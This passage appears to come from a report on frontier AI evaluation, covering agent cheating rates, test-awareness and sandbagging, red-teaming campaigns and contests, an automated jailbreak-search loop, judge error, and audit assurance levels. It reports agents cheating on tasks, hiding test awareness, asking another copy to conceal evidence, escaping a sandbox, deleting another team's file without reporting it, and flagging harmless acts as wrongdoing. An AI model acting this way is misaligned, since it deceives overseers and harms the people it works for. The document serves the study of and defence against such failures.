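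All five models cheated at least once, but we can't tell from this how often any of them did. Given enough runs, a model that cheats in one run out of a hundred will probably be counted as having cheated, just like one that cheats in half of them.

Cyber tests can also cause harm. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported in August 2026 that agents in a UK safety evaluation had taken unauthorised actions online. A month earlier, OpenAI agents had escaped from a supposedly offline cyber test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Evaluators therefore have to isolate the test environment as carefully as they write the tasks.

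### Writing the conclusion

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It didn't believe the model would allow fully automated AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. Because its own measurement was in doubt, METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is decent evidence about a typical new model, but it can't reveal a model that breaks from the trend, and finding such models is a major reason for testing before release.

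METR set a narrower scope for its work on Opus 5.5. It gathered evidence about the model's research abilities, but didn't try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in the company's policies or assess the model's alignment. Anthropic concluded that the model was far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It wrote in the system card summary that external testing produced findings consistent with this. Such findings are weaker than confirmation, because a test could also produce them if it were too limited to contradict Anthropic's conclusions.

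Good evaluators state the scope of their conclusions. METR judged Mythos 5 "likely unable to fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks, which leaves open whether it could automate shorter projects, or most of a long one. METR added that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer. In November, METR published its September observations of Claude Mythos 5.2. It called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on *verifiable* tasks, those whose results a tester can check. It referred readers to a later assessment, which drew on much more internal information, for a broader view.

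### What a clean result proves

Suppose a team tries 300 times to get a model to do something harmful, and the model never does it. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, because at any higher rate the team would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For small p, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the bound is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 trials.

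With 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. If people use the model 10 million times, that could mean up to 100,000 failures. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials are too few to tell. To lower the upper bound to one in a million, the team would need about three million clean trials. If one of the 300 trials had failed, the bound would be about 1.6%.

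This calculation assumes that trials are independent, but in real tests they often aren't. A team might reach 300 trials by asking 30 questions ten times each. If the model handles a question safely once, it will probably do so again, so repeats add less information than new questions would. A common approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of repeats per question and r is the correlation between them. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials count as about 55 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. Scoring errors also raise the bound, which doubles if the monitor misses half of all failures.

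A more serious problem is test cases that don't resemble real use. Suppose 1% of a model's uses are long agent sessions, the model fails in 20% of them, and it never fails otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 0.2%, or 20,000 failures in 10 million uses. A test made up of short questions would find none of these failures, whether it had 300 questions or three million. A larger test would give the team a tighter bound on the failure rate for short questions, but no information about long sessions.

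Hostile users make the mismatch worse because they search for a request that works and then reuse it. A failure rate of one in a million random requests offers little protection if someone can find a request that causes a failure and post it online, so evaluators combine this kind of testing with red teaming.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of ability. If a model fails all 300 attempts at a dangerous task, its success rate is probably below 1% with those prompts, tools and budget. Better elicitation changes those conditions, so the bound no longer applies.

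### When the model recognises the test

If a model can tell that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, the results don't show how it behaves in real use, even when the test cases are copied from real use. Running more trials only gives a more precise measurement of how it behaves under test. The model may look safer than it is in a test of harmful behaviour, or sandbag (deliberately underperform) in a test of dangerous abilities.

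METR could see from GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought that the model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic reported, in a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test less often than its predecessor did. Other analysis, some of it by outsiders, indicated that the model could still often distinguish tests from real use when it didn't mention them. thezvi worries that models mention tests most when they are clever enough to notice them but not yet clever enough to keep quiet. If he is right, a drop in such remarks could mean that models are getting better at hiding their awareness.

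To check whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, an evaluator can give it the same tasks in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and compare its behaviour. This takes many runs when the behaviour is rare. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%, the team needs roughly 2,300 trials in each setting. The method also works only if the model believes the ordinary-looking setting is real.

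Further training is the best-supported way so far to reveal an ability that a model is hiding, based on the sandbagging games run by Taylor and colleagues. There is no equally simple way to reveal a hidden harmful tendency, because training a model to misbehave wouldn't show the evaluator what it would have done without that training.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and told METR about incidents inside the company. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, since such training would have given the model an incentive to hide its intentions there.

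The inference is reasonable for a model that misbehaves clumsily, but catching clumsy misbehaviour provides much less evidence about careful misbehaviour. METR recognised this, noting that in some incidents the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR said it could become *more* worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It also thought a traditional pre-release test could not rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

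### What testers can learn from public access alone

An outside team can do a lot of testing without any special arrangement with a model's developer. METR has evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement. On a larger scale, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, in December 2026. The tracker includes a measure of reward hacking, which here means how often an agent cheats on an ordinary task. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. The company keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data.

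*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan counts this kind of overstepping as cheating, along with tampering with the scorer and meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

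Cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Rates for Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and those for four open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) from 16.6% to 44.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July, cheated in 14.1% of runs, and Opus 5.5, released two months later, in 4.1%.

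Gaps as wide as the one between 0.8% and 62.8% are hard to explain by chance, but the ranking near the top is less certain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The averages can also hide differences in how models cheat. With 25 equally weighted scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario, though the two would need very different fixes. The 25 scenarios also don't represent everything people ask agents to do, so the 0.8% can't be taken as the rate at which GPT-6.2 Astra cheats its users.

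Tests like these let anyone compare models under the same conditions, whether or not their developers cooperate with evaluators. But they come after release, and a tester with only a customer's access sees mainly what the agent did. GPT-6.2 Sol, a later model in the same line as GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated in 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs. Gray Swan's tasks and scoring differ from METR's, so the two results can't be compared to measure how much the rate of cheating has changed. If cheating has become rarer, either training removed the tendency or the model got better at recognising tests and hiding what it does. To tell which, an evaluator would need the model's raw reasoning, details of its training and the company's records of how it behaves in internal use.

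## How red teaming is run, by people and by automated attackers

Gray Swan's tracker runs the same 25 scenarios on every model, which makes the scores comparable but limits the tracker to kinds of failure that someone has already thought of. A red team searches for other kinds, using what it learns from each attempt to plan the next. Specialists, paid crowds and other AI models all do red teaming, and they tend to find different failures.

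### Planning a campaign

OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company designs a campaign, which is a red-teaming effort with a defined scope.

The company's own staff first choose what to look for, based on early test results, past policy problems and how they expect people to use the product. Ideally, each area comes with a hypothesis about what could go wrong, who might cause it and who would be harmed. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous or power-seeking behaviour. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned about misleading pictures and bias. It makes sense for staff to go first because they know the model best at this stage, but a danger that none of them thinks of may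 go untested. Outside experts can reduce that problem by broadening the scope once they start.

Who should red team a model depends on the risks being tested. It may take a biologist to tell whether a fluent laboratory protocol would work. For other harms, a mix of countries, languages, ages and professions matters more. Some red teamers work alone, and others belong to academic groups or specialist firms. A company can also open red teaming to the public through a contest.

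The company then decides which version of the model the red teamers will attack. Testing an early checkpoint without safeguards shows engineers what the model can do while there is still time to act on it. But an early checkpoint may be harder to use than the finished model, and later training can make the findings obsolete. Testing a nearly finished version with its safeguards on shows which attacks still work. Only the released product has every protection, including the monitoring that leads to account bans.

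When OpenAI wants to learn about unfamiliar risks, it often lets red teamers explore as they choose. For more structured testing, it may give them a particular threat to imitate and a format for reporting. The interface also affects what testers can do. Testers with an API can write a script that sends thousands of variations of a prompt, while those using the ordinary product see what a customer would see. OpenAI has also used a tool that shows several answers side by side, which would make it easier to notice when a model occasionally complies with a request it usually refuses.

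### From a successful attack to a fix

Red teamers usually record the whole exchange, the kind of harm, a severity rating and their reasons for the rating. Engineers may need the whole exchange to reproduce the failure. Recording failed attempts is also useful, because without them nobody can tell how often an attack works.

Staff at the company then decide how much each finding matters. Some findings describe behavior that breaks a written policy. Others describe behavior that no policy covers, so staff have to write a new one or change what they want the model to do. GPT-4o's red teamers, for example, found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. This could help a fraudster, and it was also a fault in the product. OpenAI used the red teamers' data to build protections against it and tests to detect it.

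Outsiders can't easily check severity ratings. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. That rating may well be right, but the disclosure is more useful than the rating because developers have an interest in rating problems with their own models as minor.

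After engineers change the model or its filters, someone has to try the attack again. Paying people to repeat old attacks on every new model would be wasteful, so OpenAI turns some findings into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, the company had GPT-4 write many more prompts like those from its red teamers. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a similar practice for GPT-6 Astra, which the company tested against jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block) from earlier testing periods.

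Retesting new models with old jailbreaks catches failures that are easy to exploit. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area the team tested.

A full cycle of attack, repair and retest can fit into about three weeks. SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, gives the dates for OpenAI's most recent flagship:

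- 26 October: SecureBio received access before release.
- 30 October: It delivered preliminary findings.
- 6 November: OpenAI supplied updated versions.
- 13 November: SecureBio delivered its final report.
- 17 November: OpenAI released the model.

The most important finding came from an early version with the biology classifiers switched off. It rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening, although comparable versions of earlier models had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided a version that refused every such request. Versions with all the safeguards on had refused throughout, so customers would probably have been protected anyway. Testers could see the weakness in the model's own refusals only with the classifiers off.

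Red teaming can also harm the people who do it, because they have to think like attackers and read disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental-health support, fair pay and informed consent. They also point out that early access to a model could give red teamers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

### How three developers describe the work in 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all combine people with automation, though each company describes different parts of the work. Anthropic reported in its June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that both its own staff and outsiders red teamed the cyber safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers that detect hacking requests and pass them to the less capable Opus 4.8, so an attacker has to get past the classifiers to use Fable 5's greater ability. Anthropic also works with outside experts on particular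 policy topics, in what it calls policy vulnerability testing.

An internal team at Google constantly probes Gemini with automated attacks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent outside testing and discusses jailbreak resistance separately for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm. The development scores in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* come from automated evaluations and exclude human red teaming, so they can't show how well the model would resist a determined expert.

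OpenAI red-teamed GPT-5.6 with human experts, external testers and a large automated search. On the company's cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests used OpenAI's own set of attacks, so a new attack might succeed more often.

### Joint work with the US and UK institutes

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of red teaming by CAISI and UK AISI. These are among the most detailed public descriptions of how outside attackers and a developer's engineers work together.

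CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and use a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that, in some circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in the session and impersonate the user on other websites.

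CAISI at first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. It then combined them with an attack on the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The team needed expertise in both software security and attacking AI models, because a conventional software tester might have dismissed the flaws as harmless and a tester who only typed prompts might never have found them.

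UK AISI's work on biological misuse took much longer. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers helpful-only models, unreleased versions of its safeguards, its internal policy guidance and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so the testers could attack the rest separately. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again.

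UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to changes in the product, and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or trained its classifiers. Testing the whole product from end to end was particularly useful because it exposed settings that let harmful material through without any check. OpenAI gives no repair times for these problems. The figure of one business day covers the repair of one serious attack on a product, so it is little evidence of how long it takes to strengthen a classifier.

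UK AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Finding a *universal* jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests, now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. An ordinary attacker would probably be banned before finding one, but OpenAI had disabled account bans for the test, so UK AISI could continue.

Anthropic gave the institutes similar access to its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to spot and block jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they knew when they were getting closer to a successful attack. They could also develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. Anthropic patched some of the flaws they found. When one universal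 jailbreak revealed a weakness in the overall design, the company restructured its safeguards to deal with every attack of that type.

Most of this evidence comes from the companies. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* briefly confirms the deep access and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. Jailbreaks were still possible after safeguards were strengthened. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported in 2026 that the institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, which worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.

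### Public contests and bug bounties

A contest brings in far more people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 frontier models, without knowing which model they faced.

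The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each giving an agent rules to follow and simulated tools, and defined what counted as breaking the rules. They released new scenarios in four weekly waves. An AI judge quickly decided whether each attack had worked, and participants could appeal to human experts from the UK and US institutes.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. Zou and colleagues mainly report the success rate per session, which is higher, presumably because people often made several attempts in one session. In a direct attack, the attacker talks to the agent, while in an indirect attack (or indirect prompt injection), the attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email.

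| What the agent did wrong | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopted a forbidden objective | 7.0% | Not tested | 7.0% |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones. This is a problem for agents that read other people's documents, because the user may have done nothing wrong and may never see the instructions hidden in them.

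Attackers repeatedly got every model to produce every kind of behaviour the contest targeted. Claude models resisted best, but still failed. OpenAI's o3 may look less resistant than it was because it joined the competition late. Bigger models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, but did not show a matching gain in resistance. The FAR.AI talk *State of Jailbreaks* attributes improvements in safeguards to effort and investment, which fits this result.

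The total of 62,000 successes overstates how many separate weaknesses people found. Some prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, so participants with one good method had an incentive to reuse it. Zou and colleagues found clusters of nearly identical attacks that worked on several models and at least five behaviours. Attacks that worked on the stronger models also tended to work on the weaker ones. Gray Swan selected 4,700 of the attacks for a benchmark and planned to keep its leaderboard private.

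In a bug bounty, an organization invites people to report flaws and pays for valid reports, as METR did when a researcher found the bug in its database tool. Anthropic finds that public bounties bring in many varied reports from a wide range of people, while expert teams are better at finding complicated flaws that take deep technical knowledge. If a bounty receives no reports, the system may be secure, or the reward may be too small for skilled people to spend a month on it.

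### Why a small failure rate doesn't stay small

If one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

An attacker who can keep trying for an afternoon without fear of a ban will probably get past even a safeguard that blocks 99% of attacks.

The contest's benchmark shows this effect with much stronger attacks. One attempt with a selected attack succeeded on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. After ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models. This is roughly what independent attempts would produce, since ten attempts with a 20% chance each would succeed at least once 89% of the time.

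Real attempts aren't independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can be too high or too low. If half of all harmful requests have a 2% chance of success and the other half have none, the average is still 1%. But for a randomly chosen request, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds only 43% of the time, because half the requests will never work. A skilled attacker pushes the figure up by learning from each failure. Measuring success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts is therefore better than calculating the 100-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate.

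Monitoring helps by limiting how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the company bans the account after ten, the attacker's overall chance falls to just under 10%. UK AISI's late attacks on OpenAI's safeguards set off many warnings, which mattered because a company can use such warnings to ban an attacker early.

Resistance can also be expressed as the cost of a successful attack. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is *c*/*p*. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research group FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with its automated toolkit, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models, and the toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6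 Sol. These results depend on the toolkit, and an attacker with a better one would spend less.

### How automated red teaming works

Finding a failure that happens once in a hundred attempts is tedious for people, so it makes sense to automate the attempts. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model write questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to pick out offensive replies. They found tens of thousands. They also trained the attacking model with a reward for each offensive reply. It got better at provoking offensive replies, but its questions became repetitive.

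An attacker that earns the same reward for its hundredth use of a trick as for its first has no reason to look for another, so it should be expected to repeat itself. Alex Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI worked on this problem in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They first had a model produce many different goals, then trained an attacker to achieve them and rewarded it for attacks that differed from its earlier ones.

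A simple version of the loop looks like this:

1. Choose a goal *g*, such as "the agent reveals another customer's records", and a budget of *N* attempts. Start with an empty record *R*.
2. The attacker model reads *g* and *R* and writes a new attempt *a*.
3. The target model responds to *a*. Save the whole transcript *t*.
4. The judge gives *t* a score *s* from 0 to 1 for how fully the attempt achieved *g*.
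5. Compare *a* with the attempts in *R* and give it a novelty score *v* from 0 to 1.
6. Add *a*, *t* and *s* to *R*. Update the attacker with the reward *s* × *v*.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until the budget runs out. People then check a sample of transcripts, including some that the judge scored as harmless, and send the confirmed failures to engineers.

The attacker can be updated by training its weights or by letting it read the record of earlier attempts. The reward multiplies the two scores because adding them would let the attacker earn points for prompts that are original but harmless. Partial scores also matter, because an attacker facing a strong target has nothing to learn from if the judge gives zero to everything short of complete success.

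Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses a similar arrangement to study how a model behaves over a long interaction. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the target's tools over many turns, and it can go back and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception, flattery and power-seeking. Petri doesn't train its auditor between runs, so the researcher reads the transcripts and revises the descriptions instead.

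Anthropic first used Petri on 14 models with 111 such descriptions. In some runs, a model tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. A classifier trained to find dangerous answers would probably have missed this behavior. But the situations the auditor invents may look artificial, so evaluation awareness is a problem here too.

By 2026 automated searches had become very large. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The company planned to continue the search after release, and to reproduce, fix and retest any reported jailbreak. The government testers also automated part of their work. Anthropic describes a system they built that started with a weak jailbreak and improved it step by step until it was universal.

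GPU hours measure the effort put into a search for attacks, but not how much of the range of possible attacks it covered. A million variations on ten ideas could use as much computing as a much broader search.

### How a judge's mistakes change the result

People can't read every transcript from a search that large, so the result depends on the AI judge. Suppose the judge flags 8% of transcripts as successful attacks. It catches 90% of the true successes, but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the true success rate is *x*, then

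0.08 = 0.90*x* + 0.05(1 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 0.03/0.85, or about 3.5%. The judge's raw figure is more than twice the true rate.

About 353 of 10,000 transcripts would contain a successful attack. The judge would catch 318 and miss 35. It would also flag 482 transcripts in which the attack had failed, so about 60% of its flags would be wrong. This happens even with a fairly good judge because failed attacks are much more common than successful ones.

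The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. Suppose people check 200 failed attacks and find that the judge wrongly flagged ten. The estimated false alarm rate is 5%, but with so small a sample the real rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. If it is 3%, the true attack success rate would be 5.7%. If it is 8% or more, false alarms alone could account for every flag. A team that wants to report a success rate of a few percent therefore has to check many failed attacks by hand, which is tedious and easy to skip.

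Using several judges helps. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Claude models with automated attacks based on 7,826 harmful requests. Five frontier models rechecked each apparent success, and at least four had to confirm it. If five judges had the error rates above and made their mistakes independently, this rule would wrongly confirm only about 0.003% of failed attacks and would recognise 92% of successful ones.

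The panel's models can't be expected to make independent errors, since models trained on similar data may misread the same answer in the same way. They might all accept confident instructions that an expert would recognise as nonsense. The panel also rechecked only apparent successes, so it couldn't find any successes that the first check had missed.

### What people and machines each miss

An automated loop needs a goal before it can start and a judge that can detect success. It would probably miss a failure like GPT-4o's imitation of its users' voices, because nobody had known to test for it. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent would also have been hard to automate in mid-2025, because someone had to work out how separate flaws could be combined, though the team did use ChatGPT Agent to help find those flaws.

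People miss rare failures because they get tired and run out of time. Google DeepMind (2025) gave this as one reason for automating its attacks on Gemini, calling manual search slow and inefficient when models change so quickly. The time a person needs also varies widely. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker says the team took about ten minutes to jailbreak one model for other kinds of harm but about five hours for biological misuse, so a tester who gave up after two hours would have reported that the biology safeguards held.

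Human judgement also has limits. Ahmad and colleagues expected that as models learned more, people would need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer was. A biology answer that only a few dozen specialists can assess is hard for a human red team to judge, and no easier for the people checking an automated judge.

Combining people and machines looks promising, but there is little evidence from AI red teaming itself. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) offers some from a related field, comparing teams in a hacking contest. On the hardest of the three challenges it analysed, a team of people working with AI solved the entire first part and got further than any team made up only of AI agents. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because some agents lacked the administrator privileges they needed to use their tools. But a team that gave its AI only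 the original task description did about as well as the agents working alone, so people seem to have helped only when they contributed knowledge the AI didn't have.

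## How auditors check a company's safety claims

A red team might fail to break the safeguards on a public product while the same company runs a more capable model internally with far weaker safeguards. The red team's result would be correct, but customers would still know little about how much risk the company creates. To assess that risk, an auditor also has to examine how the company uses AI internally, how it handles security and monitoring, and who makes its decisions.

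### Why testing one model isn't enough

Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for drawing a conclusion about a whole company from one part of it. An auditor can make this error by picking an unrepresentative model. A developer has many models, including research models, versions built for particular customers, and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. A favourable finding about the flagship model may be true without applying to the others.

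The system around a model also affects its safety, and engineers can change that system after the test by adding a tool or relaxing a filter, even if the weights stay the same. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that uses many tools over a long task. Conversely, good controls can keep a model with worrying tendencies from doing much damage.

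Security can fail in a place the auditor never examined. A company might protect its public API well but leave its stored weights exposed. A thief who copied the weights could then run the model without the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves had already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier developers.

Some proposals would have auditors examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of a company's chip use can expose an unannounced training run. A company that can't account for its computing power may not fully know what it is running, or it may be misleading the auditor. Governance includes who approves a release, how staff respond to incidents, and whether they feel pressure to cut corners. An auditor who knows who wrote a document, and what incentives they had, can better judge how far to trust it.

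The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security failures, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. The list covered every incident except those that didn't involve a frontier system or did little harm. This is decent evidence that the list describes past harms well, but the database can't include kinds of catastrophe that haven't happened yet. The proposal leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise.

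### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and four of his co-authors work at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits. Financial auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the public's belief that an audit rules out fraud, when auditors promise much less. To avoid a similar gap, Brundage and his co-authors list what the auditor has to take on trust at each AI Assurance Level (AAL). The AALs grade confidence in a finding, while Charnock and colleagues' levels AL1 to AL3 grade only access.

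| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model through an API; chain of thought; filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to several systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
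| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware itself; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

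The largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can find mistakes and carelessness, but a company that tried to deceive them might well succeed. AAL-3 auditors would catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases where even very suspicious outsiders need to trust the result, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI because evaluators can already do it. But its findings go out of date quickly and cover little beyond the system under test. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that one way to identify these developers is to look for companies that have, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, checks that the model under test is the one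 customers use, and relies mainly on direct evidence.

In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. They also acknowledge that some standards in other industries wouldn't count an AAL-1 engagement as an audit. Calling it one could create the same expectations gap the levels are meant to close, because people may remember that a company was audited but not at which level.

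A finding can also become false after publication. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with conditions and to lapse automatically when they no longer hold. Auditors might review a company's governance once or twice a year, its major releases as they happen, and the behaviour of its public API continuously.

### Checking one claim at each level

If a developer claims to monitor all its internal agents, the auditor first has to settle what that means. The claim might cover only agents that help staff with their work, or also those in training and testing. "Monitor" might mean that another model reviews the agent's activity afterwards, or that a system can block an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) deals with each of these separately.

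An AAL-1 auditor would read the monitoring policy, interview a few of the responsible staff and ask for a written statement that the claim is true. This could expose an obvious contradiction, such as a policy that exempts a research team. Otherwise the auditor could report only that nothing in the documents contradicted the claim.

With AAL-2 access, the auditor could take a random sample from the company's list of agent sessions and look for a monitoring record for each. If all 300 sessions in a sample had one, up to 1% of the sessions on the list could still be unmonitored, or 10,000 a month for a company with a million sessions a month. A larger sample would narrow this range, but it would still miss any agent whose sessions aren't on the list.

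AAL-3 auditors could look for unrecorded agents by comparing the company's total computing use with the jobs on record. If those jobs make up 97% of the total, staff have to account for the other 3%. A small group of agents might use far less than that, so auditors could mistake its use for an ordinary error in the records. At AAL-4, tamper-evident logs and hardware checks should expose even a fairly small hidden job, even if staff tried to conceal it.

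Even if the claim turns out to be true, the auditor still doesn't know whether the monitoring works, because every agent could have a monitor that misses half of all serious misbehaviour. The auditor would therefore also want someone to attack the monitoring system, as METR staff have done at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The example is realistic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says that the disclosures in Anthropic's risk report include an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. An auditor who relied on the company's word would have learned of this only if staff had noticed it and chosen to mention it.

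### Reviewing a written risk argument

Auditors can begin with a single claim or with a company's written case that the risk from its models is low. Anthropic published such a case, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025 as practice for possible future duties under its safety policy. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that the company's deployed models would take misaligned actions that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe.

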